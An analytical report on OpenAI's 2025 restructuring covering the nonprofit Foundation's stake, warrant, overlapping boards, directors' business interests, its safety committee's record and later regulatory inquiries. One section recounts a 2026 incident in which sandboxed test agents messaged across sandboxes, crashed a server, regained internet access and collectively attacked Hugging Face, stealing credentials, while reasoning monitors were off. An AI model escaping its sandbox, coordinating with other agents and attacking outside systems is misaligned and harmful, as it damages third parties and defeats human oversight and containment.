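Until October 2025 the nonprofit's board could order the company to do anything, and the company's duty to the mission came first. Outside safety and security, the Foundation's main power now is to choose the PBC's directors, who must take shareholders into account. Not For Private Gain gives the example of lobbying, where the directors may weigh profit when deciding whether to oppose a law that would serve the mission.

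The nonprofit also lost its claim to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, but under the October 2025 terms, according to Whitmer, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032 and could develop commercial uses of it independently. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when AGI was verified or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The SSC could still stop OpenAI from releasing an AGI that it judged dangerous, but if the system were safe, the Foundation would have no special say in who could use it or who profited. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss". The change removed the main reason OpenAI had given in 2019 for letting a charity own such a company.

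### The stake, the warrant and the end of the caps

In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake of about $30 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion the previous October, and it was raising money at a reported valuation of $340 billion, so the stake was between 9% and 19% of the company. The Foundation ended up with 26%, or $130 billion, which implies a total valuation of $500 billion. Part of the increase from $30 billion to $130 billion came from OpenAI's growth. At $500 billion, the earlier percentages would have been worth $44 billion to $96 billion, so the larger share added between $34 billion and $86 billion.

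The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI's announcement gives the timing as "after 15 years", which Not For Private Gain reads as within 15 years. A tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of about 16.6% a year and, if OpenAI issued no new shares, a company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI called the extra equity "significant" but has not disclosed the number of shares. Wiblin suspected that OpenAI would have advertised a large number. Whitmer answered that the financial advisers involved were unlikely to have accepted an embarrassingly small one. Because the warrant rewards the Foundation for fast growth, Not For Private Gain warns that it might bias the SSC when a release calls for caution.

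In return, the nonprofit gave up everything above the profit caps. OpenAI has not published the caps as they stood in 2025, so nobody outside can value this claim precisely. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that investors could have received at most about $272 billion. If that figure is roughly right, and the nonprofit's old claim was simply everything above it, the exchange works out as follows:

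| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The sums leave out the warrant and the years of waiting, and higher caps for later investors would raise the break-even point. They still show that the exchange leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes a merely successful company, and the Foundation now has shares it can sell to fund grants. It is far worse off if OpenAI succeeds on the scale the caps were meant for, unless the warrant is worth an enormous amount.

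thezvi put the loss at more than $250 billion and argued that OpenAI could have offered new investors uncapped shares without lifting the caps on old ones. SoftBank's terms show that at least one large investor insisted on new rules for dividing the profits. They do not show that earlier investors had to gain this much from them.

### The dispute over fairness

Three law professors argued under oath at Musk's 2026 trial over whether the nonprofit had received a fair price. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that it had twice given up significant value to others, in Microsoft's 2023 investment and in the 2025 recapitalization, without adequately assessing what it got in return. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 and that his opinions assumed Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts. A defence lawyer pointed out that the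 nonprofit's stake was by then worth about $200 billion and asked which part of the mission OpenAI could not afford. Schizer replied that a board that had done its duty could have obtained more.

John Coates of Harvard Law School, testifying for OpenAI, said that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters. He also defended the exchange, saying he would rather have 30% of $200 billion than "a much larger share of a much smaller pie", according to a live post reproduced in techyes' *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby*.

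OpenAI's other expert on the subject, Daniel Hemel of New York University, examined the 100 largest American charities. He found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries and that most of the charities had less control over theirs than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its company. He compared OpenAI to the Hershey trust, which runs a school and owns a far larger chocolate company.

Coates's criticism of Schizer is fair, since anyone who claims that someone underpaid should give a figure. But Coates's own argument fits 2019 and 2023 better than 2025. Without outside investors there would have been little value to divide, but by October 2025 most of that value already existed, and the question was how much of it the nonprofit should give up to keep attracting investment. Hemel's evidence is about what charities usually do, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's nonprofit got a good price.

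The jury found after less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, so it did not settle the matter. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI on the case, the verdict also cut short the hearings on remedies, where more of the financial evidence would have come up.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the price, and their acceptance is therefore the best evidence that it was fair. Delaware had its own financial adviser, and California based its decision on the terms being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". That standard rules out a bad deal for the nonprofit but does not require the best one available.

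### Two boards with the same members

In October 2025 every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Three of the SSC's four members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, therefore helped run the company whose releases they could stop. If the Foundation's directors removed the PBC's board, all of them except Kolter would lose their own seats on it.

One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors hear what the company's directors hear. But they owe one duty to the mission alone and another that includes shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain warned that if they were loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" as a means of control. That power would then mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

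The attorneys general dealt with only part of this problem. They gave the Foundation a year to have at least one more director who does not also sit on the PBC's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties from the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides which directors qualify.

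The consumer group Public Citizen thought the arrangement was beyond repair. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, it had urged both attorneys general to reject an earlier version that gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. After the deal, its co-president Robert Weissman, quoted by thezvi, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values. He overstates the case, since the board dismissed Altman in 2023. His doubt about the current directors is harder to answer, because they had proposed to give up control and kept it only after the attorneys general intervened.

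Jennings defended the outcome as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". The Delaware Department of Justice went further, promising that the safety mission would have primacy "throughout the OpenAI enterprise". That is more than the terms provide, because the PBC's directors may weigh profit in every decision outside safety and security. OpenAI emphasized the money, saying that the Foundation's stake and warrant positioned it to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

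Not For Private Gain took a position between the two sides. Its four signatories, Hedley and Whitmer among them, called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. Even thezvi, who called the financial terms theft, thought the control rights were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. The signatories expected the outcome to depend on what the directors did next, and asked for full-time staff for the SSC, a chief executive for the Foundation who was independent of the company, and a new director who understood AI safety.

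## How the Foundation has used its powers since October 2025

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain named five signs to watch for over the next year: directors who sit on both boards keep their two duties separate, the Foundation appoints a new independent director with relevant expertise, it appoints a chief executive independent of the company, it gives the SSC proper staff, and OpenAI tells the public more about how it pursues its mission. Only the new director has clearly been appointed. OpenAI has published too little for an outsider to judge most of the others.

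### Eleven directors and two loyalties

On 21 July 2026 two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Neither counted as the second Foundation-only director, whom the attorneys general had required the Foundation to have by late October.

The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to that place on 9 September. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and the SSC and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will take no part in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations.

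Christiano closely fits the description in the second sign. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said his joining the board neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices.

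In October 2026, critics of the restructuring published *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades OpenAI's first year under its agreement with California. It says the appointment looks like a PR move during an uproar over safety. The Foundation had to appoint somebody within seven weeks, but the agreement did not require that person to be an expert on AI safety or to think the company's precautions inadequate.

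Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the PBC's board too. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, replacing PBC directors takes six votes, so Christiano and Kolter would need the support of four colleagues who sit on both boards. In November 2023, the three outside directors needed only one more vote for a majority. Christiano and Kolter also need only one more vote for a majority on the SSC, if its other three members are the same as in October 2025.

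Most directors who sit on both boards have business interests connected with OpenAI. The table combines a list that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026 with stakes listed in *OpenAI Report Card*, largely from court filings in Musk's case.

| Director | Boards | Business interests connected with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Both | More than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including some $1.7 billion in Helion Energy |
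| Bret Taylor (chair) | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer; owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Both | None listed |
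| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | Joined after the list appeared |

The largest of these dealings is a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras about two months after the California agreement. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all own shares in Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* calls such deals "a pattern of self-dealing", which goes further than its evidence. It establishes that the stakes exist, but not that any director voted on a contract with a company he had a stake in or that OpenAI paid too much. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and those details would help show whether the charge is fair.

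The main problem for the Foundation's control is that these directors tend to gain when OpenAI grows quickly. D'Angelo was one of the SSC's four members in October 2025, and the committee may have to decide whether to hold back a product that his company sells access to.

No public evidence shows how the directors keep their two duties apart. OpenAI has not described any case in which the duties conflicted, or said whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. Not For Private Gain assumes that the required annual training took place, but nobody has confirmed it.

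### The chief executive, the staff and the public report

As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive. Its news page lists board appointments and grant programmes but nobody in that post. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to run "AI resilience" grants, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research, to run life sciences grants.

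The Foundation's staff work on giving money away. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of anyone whose job is to help the Foundation oversee the company, although the PBC must provide the staff the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. When a lawyer at Musk's trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety".

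His answer is accurate about research, but it is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop the company from releasing a model. If the chairman of both boards thinks of safety as the PBC's job, the Foundation probably isn't pressing hard for staff to check the PBC's safety work.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their findings could be very useful to the SSC. But the groups are outside assessors in a pilot scheme, and part-time directors would still need their own people to follow up on the findings.

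The fifth sign is public reporting. By early September, the PBC had not published a report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. A PBC's board decides for itself how to weigh the interests it has to consider (Claims Journal, 2026), so even a report published on time might settle little.

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had also asked OpenAI to disclose, before the annual report, the terms of the Foundation's warrant and its plans for keeping the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. A tax filing has since given a value for the warrant, but ten months later the group was still asking for the plans.

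### What the SSC has done

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model many other times. He reported no pushback from the company. The SSC is not known to have permanently stopped a release.

Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that the Foundation uses its safety powers at all. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, why, or for how long. The committee has existed since 2024, so one or both requests may date from before the recapitalization. And because management agreed to the requests, they do not show whether the committee could delay a release that management badly wanted.

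A harder test came that summer. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on unreleased models in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Not For Private Gain pieced together what followed from OpenAI's technical report, an independent investigation and press accounts:

- From 12 May, agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed this in May but did not grasp what it meant.
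- On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.
- The agents then found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code.
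- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Only then did OpenAI realize that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, were not running on these tests. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into outside systems, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious, partly because so many agents coordinated.

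Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC knew about any of this before July. Managers could not have told it about the attack, because they had not noticed it themselves, but people inside OpenAI had seen the earlier warnings for two months. Kolter is entitled to any safety information that the PBC's directors receive, so either the warnings never reached the PBC's board or the committee heard of them and the tests continued. If they never reached the board, it would have learned too little from management, as the old board did.

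The incident also involved models that OpenAI had not released, over which the committee's authority is least clear. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general meant the Foundation to oversee exactly these kinds of decisions, such as how to test a model and when to resume. Without the full text of the 2024 resolution on the committee's authority, it is uncertain whether the committee could have ordered the tests to stop.

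After the incident, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company paused some work on Astra, its next major model, until it could meet a stricter security standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

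OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. It does not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment, and OpenAI left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update. OpenAI promised that update on 18 August but had not published it when it gave Astra a Critical rating.

Astra came out within days. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026), a reprinted TechCrunch article, reports that the SSC has the final say on such releases, so the committee must have approved Astra or at least chosen not to stop it. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. Christiano joined the committee after the release. The committee may have pressed for the August pauses or the safeguards on Astra, but OpenAI presented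 both as the company's own decisions.

### The largest charity in the United States

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation has, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation's new tax filing lists $140.2 billion in PBC shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The second figure appears to be the first public value for the warrant, though it doesn't show how many shares the Foundation would receive.

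In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of this money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% but rose in value to about $190 billion. The smaller stake also makes it slightly easier for the other shareholders to remove a PBC director whom the Foundation supports. If every share carries one vote, they now need about 86% of their own votes to do so, down from 90%.

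The Foundation's spending has grown from a small base. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, about $1 for every $4,000 it held at year's end. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same *Times* report. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion that OpenAI promised for health and AI resilience in October 2025.

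Not For Private Gain finds this slow, since $1 billion is well under 1% of the Foundation's wealth and the law requires private foundations to distribute about 5%. It notes that Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money spent in the 2040s will come late. The comparison with private foundations is a little unfair, because the 5% rule does not apply to the Foundation and nearly all of its wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet listed. The Foundation also had no full-time paid staff until March, so it could easily waste billions by hurrying.

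A more pointed criticism is that the Foundation's grants may benefit OpenAI's business. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have paid for their partnerships with company money. If the PBC would otherwise have paid for OpenAI's partnership, the Foundation has in effect subsidized the company it is supposed to control.

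### Courts, regulators and the planned share listing

A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so his lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. His planned appeal could revive the case, but no court has yet decided whether the restructuring was lawful. The trial revealed more about OpenAI's governance than anything the company has published on the subject. Kolter's account of the delays, Taylor's description of the Foundation and the details of the directors' stakes all became public through the trial.

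*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) reported in July that the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to a public records request. In September the office announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. It has not said publicly which of its powers it is using, and the difference is important. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, a company that breaks its own safety framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Under its charity powers, the office could ask whether the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to oversee the company.

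The House Oversight Committee is investigating Altman's business interests, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine those interests before OpenAI lists its shares. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic under consumer protection law. None of these inquiries concerns whether the Foundation controls the company.

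Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organizations. The coalition separately asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks in full, and to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does. Aguilar and Bracy argue that buyers may not realize that a charity legally bound to put its mission above the share price would control the company, even if the charity sold its entire financial stake. They also worry about an SEC proposal to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies.

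The coalition presents disclosure as protection for investors, but it could also protect the Foundation. Shareholders who had read that a charity's committee could halt a product would have weaker grounds for complaint if it did. OpenAI's early investors signed a similar acknowledgement in 2019.

OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork for a listing by July 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that in August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees it would be a public company in 2027 "or sooner". Aguilar and Bracy mention a possible valuation of $1 trillion.

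### The report card and OpenAI's account

*OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It is more critical of OpenAI's record on safety, saying the company removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled its safety teams.

The charge about the mission is based on a real change in wording. The nonprofit's tax filing used to include the word "safely" in its mission. Gioino (2026) reported that the new version doesn't mention safety and says only that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". But the legal duties of the PBC's directors come from its certificate of incorporation, which adopts the nonprofit's mission and adds that directors may consider only that mission in safety and security decisions. The nonprofit's own articles already stated the aim in much the same words as the new filing,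 so the change removed no legal duty. It does show a weakness in the rule for safety decisions. Because the mission doesn't mention safety, a director who sincerely believes that humanity gains from an early release could approve one on that basis.

The charge about the teams is partly misdated. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four teams as if OpenAI had dissolved them all since the restructuring, but then says this took place over roughly two years. The timing fits better for the most recent case, the Preparedness team, which the report says OpenAI dissolved just before the Hugging Face incident.

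OpenAI describes the same year very differently. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation said that it controls the PBC, that the SSC governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", and that the attorneys general had helped strengthen this framework. It called Christiano an independent voice and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". This is a fair summary of the Foundation's powers, and the appointment supports the last point, but the announcement doesn't mention any decision in which the Foundation overruled the company.

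The most careful audit falls between the two. In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the 2025 agreements and found no definite breach. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, partly compliant on one and potentially noncompliant on three: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough staff and resources, and having a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board. It left three undecided, one of which was settled six days later by Christiano's appointment. It marked the other eight "presumed compliant", mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach.
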